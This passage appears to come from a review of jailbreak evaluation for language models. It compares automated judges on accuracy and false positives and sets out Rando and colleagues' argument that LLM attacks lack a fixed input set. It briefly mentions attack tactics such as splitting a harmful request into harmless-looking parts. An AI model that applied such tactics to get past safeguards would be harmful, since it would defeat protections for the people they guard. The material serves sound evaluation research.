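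In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) compared different judges on the same attacks and answers. They ran Garak, an open-source program that tests language models for weaknesses, on three models in 25 categories of attack. Most of Garak's own judges follow simple rules, such as searching for keywords. Their verdicts differed from those of a language-model judge on more than 5% of the answers in 22 categories, and on more than half of the answers in six. Disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out in a success rate, but Erez and colleagues estimate that some reported rates could still be off by up to 33 points either way.

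In the 22 categories, Garak's judges classified 72% of the answers correctly and the language-model judge 89%. These figures treat another language model's verdicts as the truth. That model agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 answers, so the 17-point difference is probably real, but the exact accuracies are less certain. The simple rules were more accurate in four categories, so replacing every judge with a language model would make some results worse.

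#### Better judges

Some automated judges are more reliable. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six of them with human labels on two sets of several hundred answers. The best, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It was 92.3% accurate on one set and 95.2% on the other, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successful. The designers of JADES created the first set, which may have favoured it, but it also came first on the second.

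The choice of judge still mattered. On the second set, the judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the answers it counted as successes were failures. Over 100 independent attempts per request, even a false-positive rate of 3.9% would make a perfectly safe model appear unsafe on 98% of requests. The problem should be smaller in practice, because that set contains no refusals, which are easier to judge and make up most of a safe model's answers. The best judges are probably accurate enough to detect large differences with a single attempt per request, but results from hundreds of attempts need human checks.

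### A problem without a fixed set of inputs

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define and evaluate than ℓp-bounded attacks. They note that "harmful" has no formal definition and that people without expert knowledge often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work. It is also unclear which inputs should count as attacks. For example, if a user asks a model to repeat a harmful text and it does, this reveals no new weakness.

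With a perturbation budget of 8/255, each image either has an adversarial example or does not, so robust accuracy has a true value even if nobody can compute it. When inputs are not limited, a success rate at 100 attempts has no such value for the model alone, because it also depends on which attack is used. Raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 with the same attack does not show how often a different attack could succeed with ten.

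Finding the strongest attack is also harder. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't follow a gradient to change it in small steps, as they can with pixels. Rando and colleagues report that people still find worse failures by hand than automated methods do. An evaluation can also be impossible to repeat, because companies update their models without notice. Attack success rates that were low on fixed tests have often risen when attackers adapted to the defence.

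Rando and colleagues also discuss the objection that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images, since a language model only has to avoid certain answers in every context, while a classifier must keep recognising cats. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is still hard to define what the model must never say. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but argue that most models still produce harmful answers under some attack, and that rare failures matter more as models become more capable.

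A third objection is that researchers have finally moved from a toy problem to the real one. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating real weaknesses is useful even without a precise definition of harm, but they recommend smaller problems with formal limits for measuring scientific progress. One such problem would let the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length to each request. The number of possible prefixes would be enormous but finite. If the model always answered the same prompt in the same way and there were an agreed definition of success, each request would again either have a working attack or not.
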